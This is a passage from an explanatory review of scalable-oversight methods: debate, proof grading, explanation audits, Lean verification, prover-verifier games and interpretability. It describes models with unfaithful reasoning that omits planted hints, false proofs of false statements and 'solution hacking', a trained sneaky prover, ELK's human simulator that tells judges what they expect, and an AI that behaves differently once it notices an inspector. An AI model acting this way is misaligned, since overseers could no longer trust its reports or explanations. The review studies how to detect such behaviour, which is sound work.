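A stricter experiment would reward Alice only when the judge accepts a false answer. Bob would be a critic trained with correct labels to give the judge accurate objections. The researchers would train Alice for as long as they could and check whether the judge's rate of accepting false answers stayed below a limit set in advance. A second run would test completeness in the same way, with an honest Alice defending true answers against a Bob who is rewarded only when the judge rejects them. Wells and colleagues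 have already shown that the second test can fail. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides software for a related comparison, measuring how much better a method scores truth-telling than deception. A test of soundness would have to examine the worst claims and the best lies as well as the average difference.

An AI judge could manage the number of debates needed, but it is a large number for people. To be 95% confident that a particular attack on a particular claim succeeds less than 5% of the time, researchers need 59 independent debates in which it never succeeds. Testing one attack on each of 100 false claims would therefore take 5,900 verdicts, nearly twelve times as many as Carro and colleagues collected from people. At ten minutes each, these would take almost 1,000 hours. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% would take about five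 times as many verdicts. Training the attackers would take far more still, so an AI would have to stand in for the human judge during training.

Using an AI judge as a stand-in for people during training creates another problem, because Carro and colleagues found that people and AI models respond differently to the same kind of debate. An attack that fools the AI judge may not fool a person, which researchers can check by showing it to people. They have no equally easy way to find attacks that would fool a person but that training discarded because they didn't fool the AI judge.

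## Whether a right answer vouches for the explanation given with it

Most debate experiments count a verdict as correct if it matches the true answer, whatever the winner said to support it. In the Google DeepMind training study, Kenton and colleagues specify that the judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not whether her reasoning is.

Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64. Alice crosses out the 6s and gets 1/4. Her answer is right, but crossing out digits is not a valid step. It would also turn 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4. If Bob points this out, a judge who follows the instructions should still vote for Alice, so Bob has no reason to mention the bad step unless he hopes to make the judge reject a correct answer.

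### How often right answers come with bad reasons

Mathematics competitions allow a rough comparison, because some require only a number and others a full proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which consists of six proof problems. Models of that time already did well in numerical-answer competitions, but the best one released before the olympiad scored just under 5%.

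*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared answers and proofs on the same problems. People judged more than 5,000 proofs written by AI models. When a correct proof was required as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

By 2026 the strongest models wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives these results from MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT:

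| Model | Competitions that ask for an answer | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements the model did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The first two columns show that a model's score on answers is a poor guide to its score on proofs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are four points apart on answers and 48 points apart on proofs. The columns cover different problems, and the olympiad has only six, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure how often it gives a right answer with a bad proof.

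For the last column, the researchers altered statements from the abstracts of recent papers to make them false, then asked each model for a proof. A model passed if it said the statement was false or that it could not prove it. GPT-5.5 claimed to have a proof for 28% of the false statements, and Claude Opus 4.6 for more than 95%. A judge who asks one of these models to explain a false claim will therefore often get an explanation.

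In a physics study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. A right answer usually came with sound steps, but not reliably enough to show that the steps were correct. Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false step in each solution without judging how much the answer depended on it, so some of the 24 may contain only harmless slips.

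These labels are uncertain. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two AI models reviewed all of them separately. The two reviews agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a false step, they named the same one only 51% of the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. In a pilot with human annotators only, pairs agreed on the exact step 43% of the time. Debate relies on a judge who can settle a dispute about a single step. Here, people with relevant training often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong, even after reading all of it.

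Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate of bad reasons in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers came from what they call solution hacking, which includes guessing, numerical search and checking a candidate answer without deriving it. The share of hacked solutions was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

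Many of these solutions may still support their answers. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. A benchmark designer can reasonably object to the solution, but a judge who wants to know whether the explanation supports the answer should accept it. Solutions that extrapolate a general formula from a few cases also count as hacks, and these do not support their answers.

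Ren and colleagues used an AI detector to count the hacks. On 300 solutions that experts had also labelled, it caught 61% of the hacks, so they call their rates lower bounds. The same figures imply that the experts had passed about a third of the solutions it flagged, so the detector also flags some solutions that aren't hacks.

Telling a model to abstain when it had no valid derivation removed most of the right answers that lacked one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, these fell from 9.4% of all problems to 2.1%. Right answers with a proper derivation also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, and the model declined to answer 27.3% of the problems.

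### Whether AI graders find the bad step

A judge who cannot check the steps might ask another AI to do it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 olympiad and asked AI models to grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 means identical grades and 0 means no more agreement than chance, with large differences counting more heavily. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The AI graders stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. The lower figure is more relevant to the judge, because nobody has a reference solution for an argument that only the AI could produce. However, agreement on partial credit is a stricter test than finding an error, and 48 solutions to six problems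 is a small sample.

AI graders did much better on the 2026 olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that three AI graders working together gave almost every solution the same mark it finally received after human review. The reviewers were checking the AI graders' marks, so the two sets of marks were not independent. The solutions also contained the models' own mistakes, which may be easier to spot than subtle errors that people planted.

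Individual graders varied in accuracy. GPT-5.4's marks came within a point of the final ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 58.9% when they deserved 47.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave itself 85.7% instead of 74.4%. Favouritism was not the only cause, since Gemini inflated Claude's marks even more than its own. But *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), summarising the Open Proof Corpus, reports that models are significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. In the training study at Google DeepMind, Alice and Bob were the same model, so Bob may share the weakness that led Alice to make a mistake.

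AI checkers also rely heavily on the final answer when they have it. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for false steps in the physics solutions, with and without the true answer, and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The true answer raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) from 0.64 to 0.80. With it, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but 8 points fewer of those with a right answer and a false step, a drop that could be due to chance.

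The researchers then gave seven of the models false answers, presented as correct. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's own answer, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When the researchers paired a sound solution with a false answer, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the model marked a sound step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong.

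The same thing could happen without deception. The published answers were incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely. A checker that relies on such an answer is likely to report an error in a correct derivation.

### Whether an AI reports its own reasons

A derivation can be valid in every step and still not describe what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right one was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning justified the chosen option on its merits and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

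Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

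Both models are now old, but the problem remains. According to Yeadon and colleagues, written reasoning in a 2026 test called MonitorBench was less revealing when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the steps in between. This makes sense because a model tends to write down information it has to work with, but it need not mention a cue that affects only its final choice.

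Models can also admit in their written reasoning that they are guessing. One model that Ren and colleagues audited wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed an answer. Such an admission is useful to a judge, but she can't infer from its absence that the model did not guess.

The hint experiments worked because the researchers had planted the cause themselves and could compare two answers to the same question. Someone who questions an AI from outside doesn't know which cause to look for.

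### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an AI that explains its decisions to a club bouncer. Suppose the bouncer refuses people over 60, which he is not allowed to do. He turns away a 62-year-old woman in disguise because of her age, but tells her that the club doesn't admit people in disguise. She is in disguise and he has refused her, so everything she can check agrees with his explanation.

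A single explanation can never expose a decision-maker who uses forbidden facts, because he can always find a permissible rule that gives the same decision in that case and offer it as his reason. Le Merrer and Trédan show that this is easy, since exactly half of all the possible rules that use only permitted facts give the decision he needs. They also describe a way to automate this for a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests). For each person, a program removes the tests that use forbidden facts, keeps the branch that person would have followed, and explains the decision using what is left.

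To catch him, somebody needs a second case. If a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, the disguise was not the reason. Let l stand for the permitted facts about a person, d and d′ for two versions of the forbidden facts, and C for the decision. The two cases clash if

C(l, d) ≠ C(l, d′)

A clash proves that the forbidden facts affect at least one decision. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that if the forbidden facts affect any decision, at least one clashing pair exists. But there may be only one, and finding it could mean trying every possible input.

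The proof assumes that the bouncer applies one fixed rule to everybody and that the questioner knows which facts are forbidden. It also assumes that the stated reason works as a general rule, so that "because you are in disguise" implies that he would refuse anyone else in disguise. A reason such as "you looked like trouble" implies nothing about the next person, so it can't contradict anything.

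To see how rare clashes are in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to classify the credit risk of German bank customers from 24 facts about each. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as forbidden. When they replaced all four with those of another real customer, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases on average. When they replaced only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27%. They estimate that a customer would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a clash if the networks use these facts. (The average rates alone would give about 106 and 1,700.)

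A regulator could easily test a few thousand pairs, although a company can limit how many queries one user makes. The larger difficulty is that the 4.25% applies only to these networks. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a judge needs an upper limit on q, the chance that a false explanation passes one check. A provider whose hidden reason affects one decision in a million has a q of 0.999999, and the judge can't learn this from the provider's answers.

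In the hint experiments, the researchers searched for clashing pairs by changing only the hint and checking whether the answer changed. A user can do the same with a language model by copying a prompt and changing one detail, but far more than 24 details might matter.

### How many cases an audit needs

Many tools explain a decision by giving a simple rule that is supposed to hold for similar cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases an outside auditor must see to check such explanations. In their model, an explanation consists of a region around the case and a rule that predicts the AI's decisions within it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses people of about her age and income if their debts exceed a certain amount. The explanation is poor if the rule wrongly predicts too many of the AI's decisions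 in the region. The auditor wants to estimate what share of all explanations are poor.

The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the AI's decision and its explanation. The auditor can test an explanation's rule on other sampled cases that fall in the same region. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 contains on average one case to test the rule on. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample size must grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases covered by the smallest region. With much less data, every method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some AI and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ. It splits the cases into two groups and uses one to test the explanations for the other.

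The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when each case involves many facts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the cases lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the AI gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer spheres. If an explanation for a case on the outer sphere divides a round region in two with a flat boundary, then either it is wrong about at least a sixth of the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion, so no group of customers could collect enough decisions to test the explanation.

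This result applies to yes-or-no decisions on randomly drawn cases, such as those an advocacy group might gather from its members. The bound does not cover a questioner who can write her own cases, because she could place them all inside the region. *XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging experiments on audits in which the auditor chooses the questions, where explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries needed. But it leaves open what happens when the explanations are wrong, which is the case that matters to a suspicious judge.

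Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing their audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A rule can match the AI's decisions in the region it covers and still mislead people about the reasons for them. They conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another way to test a self-explanation, called counterfactual simulation, is to check whether it helps a reader predict what the AI will do in a different case. Suppose Alice explains that she simplified 16/64 by crossing out the 6s. A reader would predict that she will turn 13/34 into 1/4. If she instead says that 13/34 can't be simplified, her explanation did not describe a method she generally uses. Asking her about 26/65 would not test the explanation, because crossing out the 6s gives 2/5, which is also the right answer.

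For a set of changed questions, the usual score is

precision = (predictions that match the AI's answers) ÷ (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

Suppose an AI refuses a loan and says that it refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their income. An auditor writes 200 altered applications, 80 of them with debts above that limit. The AI refuses 72 of the 80, so the explanation has a precision of 90%. But if the AI refuses 85% of all applications, a reader who always guessed "refused" without seeing the explanation would expect to get 68 of the 80 right. The explanation then adds only four correct predictions.

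Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They found that the models' explanations had low precision, and the ones people considered more plausible were not more precise. So a judge who asks whether an explanation sounds right learns little about whether it predicts what the model will do.

High precision does not prove that a self-explanation is faithful either. The AI might cite debt but actually react to postcodes, in an area where people in poorer postcodes also have more debt. Predictions based on debt would then succeed until the auditor searched for a clashing pair by changing the postcode and leaving the debt the same.

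An AI that recognises the test can also pass it by temporarily making its decisions match its explanation. The bouncer in Le Merrer and Trédan's model changes only his explanations, never his decisions. But a real bouncer who noticed an inspector could spend the evening turning away everyone in disguise, then go back to checking ages the next day. His stated reason would predict every decision the inspector saw. So the test supports a conclusion about ordinary use only if the AI can't distinguish the altered cases from real ones.

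### An AI that says what the judge would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a more fundamental limit in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen still sees a diamond.

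The owners want to ask the AI whether the diamond is there, so they train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. They train it on cases where people know the right answer. They hope to get a "direct translator", which puts what the AI knows into words. They might instead get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person looking at the screen would believe and gives that as its answer.

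The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people's beliefs are correct. Training can't favour the translator, because it rewards answers that people have labelled as right, and people can only label cases correctly when they understand them. When the thief swaps the diamond for a picture, the translator says that the diamond is gone and the simulator says that it is safe, but an owner looking at the screen has more reason to believe the simulator.

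Further questions don't help her. If she asks whether anyone has entered the vault or tampered with the camera, the simulator gives the answers she would expect from the footage. Likewise, if a judge asks an AI to justify a proof or account for a decision, a human simulator would offer the reasons she finds most convincing and answer every follow-up the same way. Unlike the bouncer's false reason, which eventually conflicts with a decision that someone can observe, the simulator's answers conflict only with facts that the judge can't see.

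The report considers the worst case and does not claim that training will produce a human simulator. It proposes several ways to favour the translator and describes a situation in which each could fail. With more capable judges, the two reporters would differ on fewer questions, since a person with a second camera could discover the theft. But they would still differ on some questions as long as the AI knows things that the judge cannot check.

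### Which kinds of correctness questioning can reach

The truth of an answer is the easiest of the four meanings to establish by questioning, and a judge can certify it where she has checks with known error rates. Most debates would need different rules to certify the steps of a supporting explanation. Bob would have to win by exposing a false step even if Alice's answer was right, as he could with 16/64. The judge would also have to decide whether harmless slips count. If they do, Bob should win against all 24 flawed physics solutions that reached right answers. Otherwise, he should win only against those whose answers depended on the false step, and the judge would have to work out which those were. Either way, hidden flaws and unreliable judges are as much of a problem for certifying steps as for certifying answers.

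Questioning can show that an AI's explanation of its own verdict is unfaithful, but it can't prove that the explanation is faithful. One inconsistent answer shows that the stated reason was incomplete or false, while a well-chosen story could produce any number of consistent answers. An auditor can still establish something narrower, such as how often a company's industry affects whether the AI accuses it. Suppose she draws 300 real files at random, changes only the industry in each, and finds that the verdict never changes. If the AI did not recognise the test, she can be 95% confident that the industry changes the verdict in fewer than 1% of such files. This may be all she needs to know before she uses the AI on the next company, but it doesn't tell her what the AI did base its verdicts on.

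Questioning the AI can't settle whether the judge understands the explanation, so someone has to question the judge. A version of counterfactual simulation would work, in which she reads the explanation and then says what would follow if one of its premises were different. Unlike the AI's hidden reasons, her answers can be checked, but only by someone who already knows what would follow.

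## Methods that check more than answers to questions

If a proof is written in a language that a computer can check, testing it doesn't require someone who knows the answers, the way testing a judge's understanding does.

### Machine-checked proof

Math Inc. used the proof assistant Lean for Price's problem. In Lean, a mathematical statement corresponds to a type of data and a proof to a program, a link that The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the program takes whole numbers k and m with a = 2k and b = 2m, and returns k + m with a derivation of a + b = 2(k + m). Lean checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. An AI gains nothing by being persuasive, because the checker only applies rules. However, the keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without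 proof, so the judge has to check that the file contains no "sorry" and no added axioms.

Translating a proof into this form used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this changed quickly in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. Axiom reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable. Independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's formalisations.

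#### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and that 127 of the 372 solutions came with Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

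A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three came from a group of results without Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

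Human checking has been much slower. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

Understanding is even further behind. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

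A judge who accepted only results with a Lean proof would have rejected the three withdrawn manuscripts, but also about two thirds of the solutions in the original release, most of which may be true. Machine checking has excellent soundness, but its completeness depends on how many true results people manage to formalise, a number that is rising quickly.

#### What the certificate covers

Lean certifies a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the original claim. Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks like ordinary subtraction may mean something else. According to a passage quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), many problems in one database are open to misinterpretation, and an expert must still work out whether a verified proof addresses the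 intended meaning. An AI that writes both the formal statement and the proof could make its task easier by changing a definition. The judge therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, but she can skip the proof.

Lean proofs save readers a lot of work. The document OpenAI released in August 2026, with ten results and their Lean proofs, was 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who cared only about whether the theorems were true could have concentrated on the formal statements. However, the certificates did not show whether earlier work had been properly credited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

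The judge may also want to know whether the written proof is correct. A Lean proof of the same theorem does not settle this, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof depends on factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the file might have concluded that her own argument was sound.

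The same thing can happen whenever the only test of a translation is whether Lean accepts it. The AI revises the formal version until it passes. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one to pass, and the flaw stays in the written version. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone then has to check that translation too.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had shown a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both a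 bound and the argument for it.

These mismatches do not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. Anders Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version once experts agree that it states the theorem correctly. But if she uses the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in her own work, she is relying on a line that Lean has not checked.

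Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical English is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a careful person can still compare one paper with one Lean file. The three mathematicians did this for two passages, and it took a great deal of manual work.

### Training an AI to write for a weaker reader

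Most explanations have no formal version, so a person or a weaker AI has to read them. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make this easier in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model to solve school arithmetic problems in two roles. They rewarded it for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the helpful prover and with wrong ones when it played the sneaky prover. In each round they retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, using the known answers, then trained the provers against it.

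As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, because they had not learned from thousands of labelled deceptions as the verifier had. A developer who deploys only the helpful prover gets more readable solutions, but no limit on how often a deceptive one would fool a person.

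Training the model to write readable solutions also limited its accuracy gains. Training it only to get answers right improved its accuracy about twice as much, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people with little time made nearly twice as many errors when checking them. The separate translator in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* is meant to avoid this trade-off, but it has the same weakness as translation into Lean. If the translator is rewarded only when the checker approves, it may replace a bad argument with a good one, in which case the reader learns nothing about the original.

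A strict soundness test requires an attacker like the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues could train one because they had the answer to every problem, but a developer would not have answers to the questions that most need checking.

### Showing the judge part of the input

For some decisions, the explanation is the part of the input that mattered, such as the region of a scan that shows a tumour. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al., 2024) presents a way to guarantee some property of such explanations.

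Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Merlin, a helpful AI, sees the whole photograph and shows a small part of it to Arthur, another AI. Arthur names the animal or declines to answer. If they train together without an opponent, they can develop a code. Merlin might show the top left corner of every cat photograph and the bottom right corner of every dog photograph. Arthur would always be right, but the corners would show no part of an animal.

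Wäldchen and colleagues add a third player, Morgana, who shows Arthur parts of photographs to make him name the wrong animal. If Arthur takes a top left corner to mean "cat", she shows him the top left corner of a dog photograph. To do well against her, he has to decline to answer unless the part itself distinguishes cats from dogs. Merlin then has to show him parts that do, such as whiskers or a muzzle.

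The guarantee concerns the precision of the parts that Merlin shows. To find the precision of one part, take all the photographs that contain it and work out what share of them show the same animal. Let ε_c be the highest rate, for either animal, at which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and let ε_s be the highest rate at which Morgana gets a wrong one. If cats and dogs are equally common and Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding useful parts, then

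average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s)

If ε_c is 5%, ε_s is 1% and κ is 1, the average precision is at least 94%, so someone who saw only Merlin's selection could usually tell which animal the photograph showed.

κ measures how unevenly misleading parts can be spread over the photographs. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each animal. Each cat photograph contains a different household object, and a single dog photograph contains all 100 objects. If Merlin shows the object and Arthur answers "cat", Arthur is right for every cat photograph. But each object appears in one cat photograph and one dog photograph, so it carries no information about the animal. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the one dog photograph that contains the objects, so ε_s is 1%. κ is 100 in this example, and the formula gives a limit no better than guessing.

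Real collections of photographs are probably less contrived, but κ is hard to calculate for them. The guarantee also depends on how well Morgana searches, because a weak network that misses the parts that would fool Arthur will make the measured ε_s too low. Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on small datasets such as handwritten digits, which are much simpler than medical scans.

Arthur sees only the selected part of the photograph, so his answer can't depend on anything else in it. This gives the method a limited kind of faithfulness that a written self-explanation lacks. It shows where the evidence for his answer came from, but not how he used that evidence. For example, a patch of fur might have convinced him by its colour or by its texture.

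### Changing the model's internals

A developer with access to a model's internals can test a self-explanation more directly. If the explanation names an intermediate step, the developer finds the component that seems to represent that step, alters the component, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested an explanation of a model's answer by changing the model's internal features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. A natural explanation is that the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found features associated with Texas and replaced them with features associated with California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence for the explanation than if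 the model had only stopped answering Austin, because damaging almost any important component might do that, but few changes would make the model name the capital of California.

The same study found that a model had explained its own arithmetic incorrectly. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Its answer, 95, and the school method are both correct, so no question about arithmetic would have revealed that the model had used a different method.

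The researchers say that their technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured just part of the computation, and tracing that part took hours for prompts of a few dozen words. They study the model through a simpler substitute network, which may not represent the model faithfully. If disabling a component has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because other components can sometimes compensate for it. The experiments are evidence that such tests are possible, but they used a model that is now old, so they don't show that the tests work on current models with very long chains of reasoning.

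In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether models can report their own internal states by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time. The result suggests that self-reports sometimes depend on what happens inside the model, but a judge could not rely on them when the model misses about four cases out of five.

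Tests on a model's internals can confirm that a named step contributed to an answer in the cases tested. They don't show whether the answer is true, and a judge outside the company usually can't run them.

### Letting the models settle their differences

Debate rewards each AI for persuading the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops that reward and instructs two AIs to find the right answer together. Each answers the question separately. If they disagree, they exchange arguments for up to five turns, stopping early if they reach agreement. At every turn, each model identifies the crux, the premise or step the dispute depends on, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After the exchange, a weaker model reads it and gives the final answer.

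The researchers used 620 hard multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions on which the two stronger models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
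| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than the 50% a judge would have scored by tossing a coin between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did better, but always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, though the judge would have needed to know which model was stronger.

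The results also differed between the pairs, which the average doesn't show. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi, disagreement resolution reached 67.6%, more than 20 points above debate and slightly above Kimi alone. For GPT-4o and Claude, it reached 56.5%, below the 59.3% for separate arguments. Disagreement resolution lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger and could make better use of a debate.

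The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The two models agreed by the end in almost every case, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of those shared answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. They describe the judge as verifying the consensus, but it verified little, since it accepted nearly every consensus, true or false. The models' stated confidence would not have helped it either, because they were often confident when they switched to a wrong answer or kept one.

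Accuracy therefore depends on the two models, and Jiang and colleagues assume that both follow their instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that if a model is dishonest, their method is as vulnerable as debate. It may be more vulnerable in one respect, because a dishonest model can persuade its partner to agree, leaving the judge with no opposing case to read, whereas a debater who disagrees has to keep attacking. Two copies of the same model could also share an error from the start and never trigger the procedure. The method can improve answers from honest models that make different mistakes, but it sets no limit on how often false claims are accepted.

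### Making the judge pass a test

A developer who wants the judge to understand an explanation could require her to use it on new cases before it counts as accepted. The judge would read the explanation, put it away, and answer questions that neither she nor the AI had seen.

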